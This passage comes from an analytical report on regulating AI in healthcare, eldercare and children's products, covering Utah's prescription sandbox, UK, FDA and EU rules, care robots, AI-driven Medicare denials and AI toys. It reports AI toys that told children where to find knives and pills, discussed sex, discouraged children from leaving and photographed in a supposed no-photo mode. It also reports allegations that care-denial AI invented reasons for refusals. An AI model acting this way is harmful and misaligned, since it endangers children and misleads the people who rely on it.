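The draft doesn't specify what happens to a system that passes every phase. A sandbox agreement lasts up to 12 months and the Office can extend it twice, so a successful company might still have no permanent permission after three years. State officials have discussed several long-term options, including a licence modelled on a doctor's, with federal evaluation followed by a supervised "digital residency". Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for licensing clinical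 AI.

The programme is expanding faster than its first results are coming in. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

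Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Many requests may have ended early, for example because an identity check failed. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached that number by September. The pilot's initial term ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December.

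### Learner plates in Britain

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended staged authorisation in September 2026. It compared the idea to learner plates, the red L that new drivers display until they pass their test. It also discussed "earned autonomy", where a system gains freedom to act by performing well under supervision. Its other recommendations included continuous monitoring, safety information for the public and stronger regulatory powers. The government responded in October, but the recommendations can't protect patients until they become rules.

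Learner plates tell other road users that a driver is still learning. Patients could benefit from a similar notice about which stage an AI system has reached, especially since the British public wants human oversight even for low-risk uses. A learner also sits beside someone who can take over before a crash. Phase one in Utah resembles this arrangement, but phase two is closer to reviewing the drive after it ends.

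Passing a test is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a driver. An examiner can judge a driver in under an hour because someone who handles one roundabout well can usually handle the next, but a language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when a patient words it differently. A developer may also replace a tested model with a new version overnight, which can't happen with a licensed driver. An update that affects clinical decisions should therefore return the system to supervised use until the new version has been tested.

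### Federal rules in the United States

States license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA, a federal agency, regulates medical products. Utah could waive its own rules for Doctronic but not federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A decision not to intervene would not mean the FDA had found these programs safe.

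Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A tool that suggests a prescription renewal to a nurse and shows her the reasons might be exempt. The same tool would lose the exemption if it sent the order itself or advised the patient directly.

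This resembles the line between advice and delegated action, but the exemption depends on professionals checking the reasons, and experiments on automation bias give grounds to doubt that they do. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and relaxed its approach to some tools that give a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A single recommendation is convenient, but it gives a tired doctor less reason to consider alternatives.

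If software counts as a medical device, the evidence the FDA requires depends on the risk. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that they are about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, and the highest-risk devices need direct evidence of their own safety and effectiveness. The FDA authorises a product for a stated use, which suits software that adjusts insulin much better than a chatbot that will discuss anything. Its outside advisers considered generative AI devices in November 2024 and mental health products based on generative AI a year later. A chatbot's maker may be able to avoid device rules by describing it as a source of general information, even if parents use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

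The FDA partly addresses scope creep by letting a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Suppose a plan allows retraining on data from new patients as long as the system misses no more kidney problems than before. The maker could retrain the system every month, but would need new permission to let it treat children. Such a plan would fill a gap in Doctronic's agreement.

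Other federal changes point towards wider use of medical AI with less disclosure. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, developers of certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. Hospitals could still ask for this information, but they would lose a standard source of it. A draft bill from Senator Cassidy would have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

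### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people in ways that cause significant harm. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet detailed requirements. Providers of systems such as ordinary chatbots mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and the Act imposes few requirements on most other software.

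Under the EU AI Act, a care system can count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that recommends or makes treatment decisions will often fall into this group. A system can also qualify if the Act lists its use, such as triaging emergency patients or helping a public authority decide who qualifies for healthcare services. These categories can miss some risks. A door lock sold for home security may be in neither group, even if a family uses it to confine a woman with dementia.

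The maker of a high-risk system has to identify and reduce its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, design the system to log its activity, and show that it is accurate and secure. People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it. After release, the maker has to monitor performance and report serious incidents. A hospital that uses the system must assign people with the right training to oversee it and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

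Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were generally due to start in August 2026, with some following in August 2027, according to *Healthy AI*, a review of 2025 by the law firm Sheppard. The EU then postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

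The delay gives companies time to prepare and officials time to finish technical standards. It also means a European hospital could buy an AI system in 2027 before the Act's human oversight requirements apply to it. Existing medical device law still covers many such systems, but its rules are less detailed on matters specific to AI, such as training data and whether staff can realistically override a decision.

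### Evidence required and the power to stop

The four regimes have different requirements, which apply at different times. The British row lists the Commission's proposals, and the European row includes duties that the EU has postponed.

| Regime | Before wider use | After release | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah sandbox | A safety plan, then agreement with doctors on real patients | Monthly reports and reviews of a sample | The Office, at any time and for any reason |
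| UK proposal | Safe performance under supervision | Continuous monitoring and public safety information | The regulator, with stronger powers |
| US FDA | Evidence suited to the device's risk | Reports of serious harm, and approval for major changes | The FDA, through recalls or withdrawn authorisation |
| EU AI Act | Proof of meeting the high-risk requirements | Monitoring, logs and incident reports | National authorities, the maker or the hospital |

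Staging has an advantage over a single approval because the evidence comes from the patients and clinics that will use the system. But the stages are too short to detect rare harms. If all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's original first two phases avoided injury, that would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 400. A regulator would learn about harms that affect 1 in 10,000 patients only after the system is acting alone.

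A regulator's power to stop a system is useful only if the regulator learns about problems. Utah's Office has very broad power, but Doctronic must report only complaints made to it and harms it becomes aware of. A man whose kidneys fail six weeks after a renewal may never contact the company, and his hospital may not know that software renewed his prescription. The State of Utah's slides on its medical AI work group list the lack of standard reporting for adverse events and near misses as a gap. The state could start to close this gap by matching the pilot's patients against hospital admissions, with their consent.

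## Eldercare robots, monitoring and the allocation of care

Medical regulators deal mainly with acts such as diagnosing and prescribing, but much of what an older person depends on lies outside medicine. She may need help getting out of bed, somebody to notice if she falls, and enough paid hours of home care to stay out of a nursing home. AI systems now make decisions in all three areas. A care robot decides how to move around her and what to say. A monitoring system decides whether to raise an alarm over a noise in her bathroom. An allocation system, which usually has no contact with her, decides how many hours of help she gets or whether an insurer pays for a treatment.

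### Robots in homes and nursing homes

Most care robots in use remind people to do things or keep them company. Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, lives with a wheeled robot called Stretch 4. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks whether he wants to exercise or reminds him to eat or drink. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that his wife, who uses a wheelchair, looked into robots because she couldn't find enough home care. Marquis can always say no, so the robot decides little more than when to ask. One household's experience can't show how much such robots improve people's health.

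Robots for heavier care work are mostly still at the research stage. Two Cardiff University researchers explain in Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) that today's companion machines can't help people up after a fall, wash them or dress them. Most humanoid robots also run for only 90 minutes to five hours on a charge. In October, a researcher from Waseda University in Japan presented work on humanoids that dress people and change their position in bed, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

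In South Korea, local governments have given thousands of older people who live alone a talking doll, Hyodol, which reminds them to take their medicine. A survey of 104 older Koreans found that 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit. Nursing home workers wanted machines for the physical work, especially walking with residents to prevent falls.

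A community centre in the Chinese city of Hefei uses a robot with cameras to assess older people's mental health from their faces and small movements, according to the state media report *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (People's Daily, 2026). This use is worrying because a review cited by the Cardiff researchers found that emotion-detection systems performed worst on older faces.

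Good measurements of what robots achieve are rare. Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, ran a randomised trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care facilities. Some residents got a furry robotic seal called PARO, some got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the rest had their usual care. The working seal improved pleasure and agitation more than usual care did, but it beat the disabled seal only at engaging residents, so much of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold.

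The evidence from nursing homes in Japan is more encouraging. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that homes that adopted robots kept more of their staff, used restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. Staff also spent a larger share of their time on tasks that involve human touch. Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of these differences.

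### The safety standard for care robots

The main guarantee for these machines is ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, which can fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, such as powered leg supports; and robots that carry people. Makers must eliminate each hazard or reduce its risk to an acceptable level through safe design, protective measures and instructions for use. The hazards include collisions, instability, battery faults, contact with moving parts, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot.

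The 2014 edition was still current in mid-2026, when its replacement was in the final stage of approval. The draft, ISO's *Robotics*, extends the standard to service robots in homes and businesses and sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. It doesn't cover medical robots.

Neither edition sets requirements for dignity. A robot could meet every physical limit and still lift a woman while she is undressed in front of a visitor, or after she has said no. A safety standard need not cover dignity, but a family could easily assume that the certificate does. BS 8611, a British guide, discusses ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy, but it offers guidance to designers and has no test that a robot could pass or fail.

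### What care may lose without human carers

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots can't meet older people's need for company. In their view, a woman who is happier because she believes a robot cares about her is mistaken about her own life, and this happiness doesn't really benefit her. They also expected robots to displace people, because managers who need to cut costs would be tempted to replace staff. Even a cleaning robot could do harm if it replaced the only person an older person spoke to that day.

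Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) considers what carers may never learn if they hand their work to machines. Looking after somebody can teach patience and empathy, and it shows people what it means to depend on one another. But Vallor also recognises that exhausted people give poor care, and that a robot which does some of the work could help them to continue.

The case for eldercare robots is that they could help older people stay independent and ease the shortage of staff. Technology and Society's *Taking Care With Caregiving Robots* (2022) cites a forecast that the United States will be short of 355,000 paid caregivers by 2040. Robots don't get tired or dislike anyone, and they can be installed in the home of a person who would otherwise have to leave it. Some people may also prefer a machine's help in the bathroom to a stranger's. However, the same essay argues that the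 shortage is partly artificial, because better pay would attract more carers. Morgan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Social Care in Aging Societies* (2021) adds that companionship matters as much as help with tasks, so a robot that did every chore would still leave much of the need unmet.

The worry about deception seems weak for Stretch 4, which people have compared to a coat hanger, and much stronger for a furry seal held by a woman with advanced dementia. Even then, her comfort matters, and nobody has to tell her that the seal loves her. Displacement of human care is a more serious danger, but it depends on how managers use the time that robots save. The Japanese evidence suggests that staff there spent it with residents. A home under pressure to cut costs might dismiss staff instead. Homes could guarantee each resident a minimum number of hours with human carers, however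 many robots they buy, but ISO 13482 doesn't require this.

### Setting a fall alarm

Monitoring is much more mature than physical help. In Hefei, door sensors and smoke detectors monitor more than 600 older people who live alone. If a door hasn't moved for 24 hours, the system alerts a community worker, and relatives and officials can also respond. The system produces about a dozen alerts a day. A person who falls just after coming home could lie on the floor for almost a day before the door sensor raises an alert.

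Personal alarm buttons bring help faster, but only if people press them. Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed people over 90 in Cambridge for *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor, and summoning help*. Most of those who lay on the floor for a long time didn't use an alarm, although alarms were widely available. Someone with dementia may forget she has a button. An automatic detector avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how likely a fall must be before the detector calls for help.

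Suppose a company puts fall detectors in 100 homes. Over a year, the residents have 100 falls after which they can't get up, and 20,000 harmless events that look rather like falls, such as sitting down heavily. The detector scores each event and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. With invented figures, three possible thresholds might perform like this:

| Threshold | Falls detected | Falls missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
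|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 20 | 78% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more falls but adds 180 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a fall is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it from medium to low catches eight more falls but adds 800 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a fall is more than 100 times as bad. The medium threshold is therefore best for anyone who thinks missing a fall is between nine and 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

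If a false alarm wastes $20 of a carer's time and a missed fall does $5,000 of harm on average, the ratio is 250, which favours the low threshold. But this assumes that carers respond to every alarm, even though about ten in eleven would be false. If they came to ignore one alarm in ten, about 88 people would get help, fewer than the 90 who would get it at the medium threshold if carers responded to every alarm.

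False alarms also reduce privacy, because each one may lead someone to come to the door or check a camera while the person being monitored is in the bath. A better sensor could reduce both kinds of error, but often by collecting more information. A door sensor records very little, while a camera can distinguish a fall from a dropped towel but also films the person undressing. In the South Korean survey, the function older people wanted most was safety checks in the bathroom, where they have the most privacy to lose.

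Those who might set the alarm threshold have different interests. A company that expects lawsuits over missed falls, but not over lost privacy, will prefer a low threshold, while an understaffed nursing home will prefer a high one. A daughter who answers the alarm at night may want a low threshold because she is frightened, or a high one because she is exhausted.

The woman herself is the best person to choose the alarm's setting, while she can still understand the choice. Many people with early dementia can say whether they would accept a camera, and whether they would rather risk lying on the floor for an hour after a fall than have strangers walk in. When she can no longer choose, her surrogate should follow those wishes, with advice from a clinician on how likely she is to fall. Somebody who neither sells the alarm nor responds to it should review the setting every few months, or sooner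 if she keeps covering the sensor.

The Hefei scheme offers one useful guarantee, that a named chain of people will respond to every alert. The published account doesn't include how many alerts were real or how many emergencies the sensors missed. A family buying a detector needs both figures, measured at the alert threshold it will use and in homes where people with dementia live. Tests in which young volunteers fall onto mattresses are a poor substitute. The detector decides alone when not to send an alert, and no one reviews those decisions.

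### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, used to have a carer for 56 hours a week through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016, a nurse assessed her with a new computer system, which cut her care to 32 hours a week even though her condition hadn't improved. Lecher (2018) reports her case in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*.

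Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. The new system used about 60 facts about each person to sort people into groups, and gave each group a fixed number of hours. The state argued that nurses had been subjective and that the software would treat people with the same needs equally. Equal treatment is a reasonable aim, and some people did get more hours. But the person assessing Dobbs couldn't explain the result to her or change it.

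Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed that the software was not following its own design. It failed to account properly for diabetes, and a coding error involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the system because officials hadn't given the public proper notice of the change. The state later adopted a different method. The ruling was about procedure, so it didn't settle how much care Dobbs should have had or how accurate such a system must be.

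### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A similar dispute over nursing home care has lasted three years. Many older Americans get their Medicare cover through private insurers, in Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it had used the tool's predictions to override doctors and end payment early. One of the patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent at least $12,000 a month on his care until he died about a year later.

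UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps staff and families plan care, that its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if 100,000 patients were denied, about 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. Even so, an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to check a random sample of the denials that patients didn't appeal.

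In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. This statement is a guarantee because a court can hold the company to it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the company has also had to hand over internal information. That information may eventually show how often staff departed from the tool's predictions.

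The problem may extend beyond one tool or company. Truthout's *The Trump Administration Is Planning to Use AI to Deny Medicare Authorizations* describes an October 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS denied requests for care after a hospital stay at disproportionately high rates.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, under a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Officials chose services they considered prone to overuse or fraud, and there is some basis for that view. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF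 Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

A technology company in each state uses AI to check requests against Medicare's existing rules. Doctors can instead treat the patient first and send the claim afterwards, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so doctors risk not being paid.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, needed a steroid injection as part of a back procedure. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that Medicare refused the injection three times, and that he learned after the third refusal that AI had made the decision. He offered to pay the $600 it might cost and had the procedure, but still didn't know whether he would get a bill.

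Under the government's rules, AI alone should never have refused him. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says that a licensed clinician must review every refusal and that doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. Jeremy Friese, who heads Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that the company's AI can only approve requests, and that a nurse or doctor looks at everything else. Delegating only approvals to AI is sensible, because a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain, while a wrong approval usually costs money.

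The design still depends on the reviewers. BBC Science Focus describes Humata's AI as 88% accurate, but KFF Health News defines the figure more narrowly, as the share of requests with supporting clinical data that the AI immediately approves. If the data support 800 of 1,000 requests, the AI approves 704 and leaves the other 96 among the 296 that go to staff. Reviewers who see mostly unsupported requests may come to assume that the next one is unsupported too. A radiologist in Oklahoma recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and the reviewer still refused the request because of numbness. Doctors suspect that AI invented some of the reasons for refusals, though Friese said he had heard of no such cases.

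Patients have faced delays as well as refusals. CMS promised decisions within 72 hours, but OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that approvals at the University of Washington's four hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the agency's records and found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days and that two contractors had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. Virtix, the contractor that covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved. Virtix says refusals can result from missing documents, so the refusal numbers alone don't prove that patients were entitled to the treatment.

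In letters released in October, CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" and warned three other contractors about delays and missing paperwork. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the New Jersey contractor took full responsibility for its backlog, while the Arizona contractor blamed technical problems and a rushed start. Hanson adds that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the pilot, says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

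### Paying contractors for refusals

The contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS argues that this doesn't reward bad refusals, because it withholds the payment if a refusal is overturned, pays only once per patient for each service, and cuts the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate. But EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%.

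Suppose a contractor earns $200 for each refusal that stands. If it correctly refuses 100 requests, it earns $20,000. If it wrongly refuses another 100 and half of those are overturned, it is paid for 150 refusals. Even after the full 10% cut, it earns $27,000. The extra reviews and resubmissions would use up some of the extra $7,000, and CMS can end the contract, but the payments still reward refusing too many requests. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims don't have this incentive, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

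Like Arkansas, the federal government may have skipped a required step. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in May that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR before the notice took effect. The health department had treated the notice as guidance that it didn't need to submit. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding for the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December.

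Patients in the pilot have some guarantees. Medicare's coverage rules haven't changed, a clinician must review each refusal, and patients can appeal. But nobody has promised them a maximum error rate. Such a promise would require independent doctors to check a random sample of refusals, including those that no one appealed. The 72-hour target also does little for a patient whose request is still waiting on the fourth day. Before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Medicare could make a similar rule permanent and approve any complete request that has waited more than 72 hours. Contractors' delays would then cost the government money for some unnecessary injections instead of leaving patients in pain.

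## AI toys, child monitoring and child-protection decisions

When an older woman can no longer make a choice, the people around her can at least consider what she used to want, but a four-year-old has no earlier wishes to consult. She is still working out what she likes, whom to trust and how friends treat each other, and a toy that talks to her every day may influence all of this. A promise that the toy will follow her values therefore guarantees very little, because it could be satisfied by the toy changing her values.

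A young child can't give consent, so a parent gives it for her. Parents usually know their child far better than any company does, but their wishes can differ from her interests. A father who needs half an hour to cook may want a toy that holds her attention for as long as possible, while she might be better off getting bored and finding something else to do. The conflict is more serious when a teenager tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her. A company that sends parents a summary of every conversation could put her in danger.

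### What talking toys told testers

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, examined four AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy, which reportedly told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags (The New York Times, *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*). Combs (2025) adds that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sex in depth in conversations of more than ten minutes. PIRG also found that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

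FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and changed its Kumma bear after an internal audit. OpenAI suspended the company, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The changes seem to have worked. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

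Alilo, which markets a plastic bunny for children as young as three, had also promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's 2025 tests. In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit advice, and it told a researcher where to look for bleach and knives. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, much as the models in the study by Mishra and colleagues gave worse advice after their first reply. The maker of another toy, the Ropet, says that one of its modes prevents new photos. This claim was specific enough to test, and the toy photographed a researcher while in that mode.

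Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), an assessment by an American non-profit, rated the risk of such toys "unacceptable". In its tests of three toys, 27% of outputs were not appropriate for children. That figure depends on what the testers asked, so it doesn't show how often a child at play would hear inappropriate replies. Even a much lower rate would matter, though. If one reply in 10,000 were dangerous and 100,000 children each heard 100 replies a day, together they would hear about 1,000 dangerous replies daily. A tester who collected 300 replies would have only about a 3% chance of finding one.

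Responsibility for what a toy says is often unclear. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models despite the company's age rules. PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and the major AI companies asked developers only for an email address and a credit card. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show they are safe. Many of the Amazon listings the groups and experts found promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to follow the law, but US law places very few limits on what a toy may tell a child.

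### Children's trust in machines that talk

Common Sense Media warns that young children can't reliably tell AI from real people. Older children can, but many still treat a robot as more than an object. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (Kahn and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An adult then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it said that this was unfair and that it was scared. Most of the children believed the robot had feelings and could be their friend, though fewer thought it deserved rights such as a vote.

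Children may also trust a robot's answer over what they see. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues asked children aged seven to nine to compare the lengths of lines. Alone, the children were right 87% of the time. When a group of small robots gave wrong answers first, this fell to 75%, and 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. The robots did not sway adults.

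By age five, many children can judge whether to trust a speaker by how accurate it has been, if they can recognize its mistakes. Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, showed preschoolers a robot that named familiar objects correctly and a person who named them wrongly. Five-year-olds then preferred to learn new words from the robot, while three-year-olds had no clear preference. Children can't judge advice about matches this way, because they can't recognize mistakes in it as they can a wrong name for a ball.

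These robots followed scripts or were controlled by operators. The toys now on sale may say they "love" a child and remember earlier conversations, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). This could make them more influential, though the experiments can't show by how much. Common Sense Media has since tested the most popular chatbot toys, and Jenny Radesky, who contributed to its report, says it found their sycophantic features harmful to child development (Marketplace's *Some AI toys may be unsafe for kids, report finds* (2026)). Talking to a companion that always agrees gives a child little practice at handling disagreement with other people.

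### The robot nanny dispute

Noel and Amanda Sharkey anticipated some of this in *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), which asked what would happen if parents left children with robots for much of the day. To form a secure attachment, an infant needs a carer who notices its moods and responds to them sensitively. A robot could imitate affection but would often misread the child, so the Sharkeys feared that children with little other care would suffer as neglected children do. They also worried about letting robots restrain children. Most people would want a robot to stop a child from running into the road, but a robot able to do that could also stop the child from doing something safe that it mistook for dangerous.

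Other researchers replied in the same journal. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Joanna Bryson doubted the harm would be as serious as the Sharkeys feared. Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse thought it was too early to worry, given how little robots could do. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who built robots to help children with autism, looked at useful roles for robots in childcare.

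The two sides were partly discussing different amounts of use. Half an hour with a robot while a parent cooks is very different from ten hours a day in place of a parent, and no ethical experiment could test the second. The fair comparison also depends on the home, since a robot might replace a television in one family and a grandmother in another. Belpaeme and Morse's point has weakened the most since 2010. Robots still can't change a nappy, but conversation was a large part of what they lacked then, and a toy that talks well can keep a child occupied for much longer.

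Gopnik treats care as a model for aligning AI. Each generation of parents has to raise intelligent, independent beings who share many of its values but can also revise or reject them. Carers pass on what they know while giving children a protected place to experiment. Gopnik thinks people might have to treat truly autonomous AI in a similar way, deciding when to control it and when to let it act on its own.

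In that picture the human is the carer and the AI is the child. A talking toy reverses the roles, which makes Gopnik's standard very demanding, because a good carer helps a child become someone who can make her own decisions, and the child should need the carer less as she grows. Alilo charges $4.99 a month for its bunny's chatbot, so it earns more if the child keeps needing it. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers a related rule, that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy.

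Gopnik's argument suggests what to measure, although it doesn't provide a test that a toy could pass, and plenty of loving parents hand on bad values. A study could follow children for six months after they get a toy and record whether they play more or less with other people and how they react when the toy is taken away.

### Laws on companion chatbots and AI toys

California's governor signed 13 laws on children's online safety on 10 September 2026, including one that bans the sale of toys with a companion chatbot. Belsky (2026), in *When a toy becomes a friend*, reported in early December that this pause on sales is going ahead. The ban covers products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations, so an ordinary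 smart speaker is exempt. A seller couldn't avoid the ban by listing a toy for age 16 while marketing it for three-year-olds.

Another of the laws, Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots in general. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. By default, a child may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not use its memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, claiming to have emotions, or discouraging breaks. They must also undergo independent audits, and must complete a new risk assessment before releasing a substantially modified version.

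The law also allows for cases where a parent is a danger to the child. Lecher describes a duty to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) doesn't always require this. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

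Critics prefer narrower rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of blanket bans. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban denies children potentially beneficial technology. A pause seems reasonable, since the benefits are still mostly hypothetical and a child loses little by waiting four years for these toys. But nobody is required to run supervised trials during the ban, which expires at the start of 2031 whether or not there is new evidence.

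Federal law sets safety standards for toy hazards such as choking and lead, but not for the AI in a toy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission told Congress that it lacks explicit authority to assess mental or emotional harm, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026). Several bills had cleared Senate committees by August, including a group described in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026), but none had become law. The committee's version of the toy bill, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), calls for a study and an action plan. The GUARD Act would go much further and ban AI companions for minors, according to The Fulcrum.

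| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 867 | Bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law | Time limits, audits and banned behaviours | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 |
| US Children's AI Toy Safety Act | A study and an action plan | Cleared committee in August 2026 |
| US GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for minors | Cleared committee 22–0 |
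| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Makers must consider risks to mental health | In force; applies from August 2030 |

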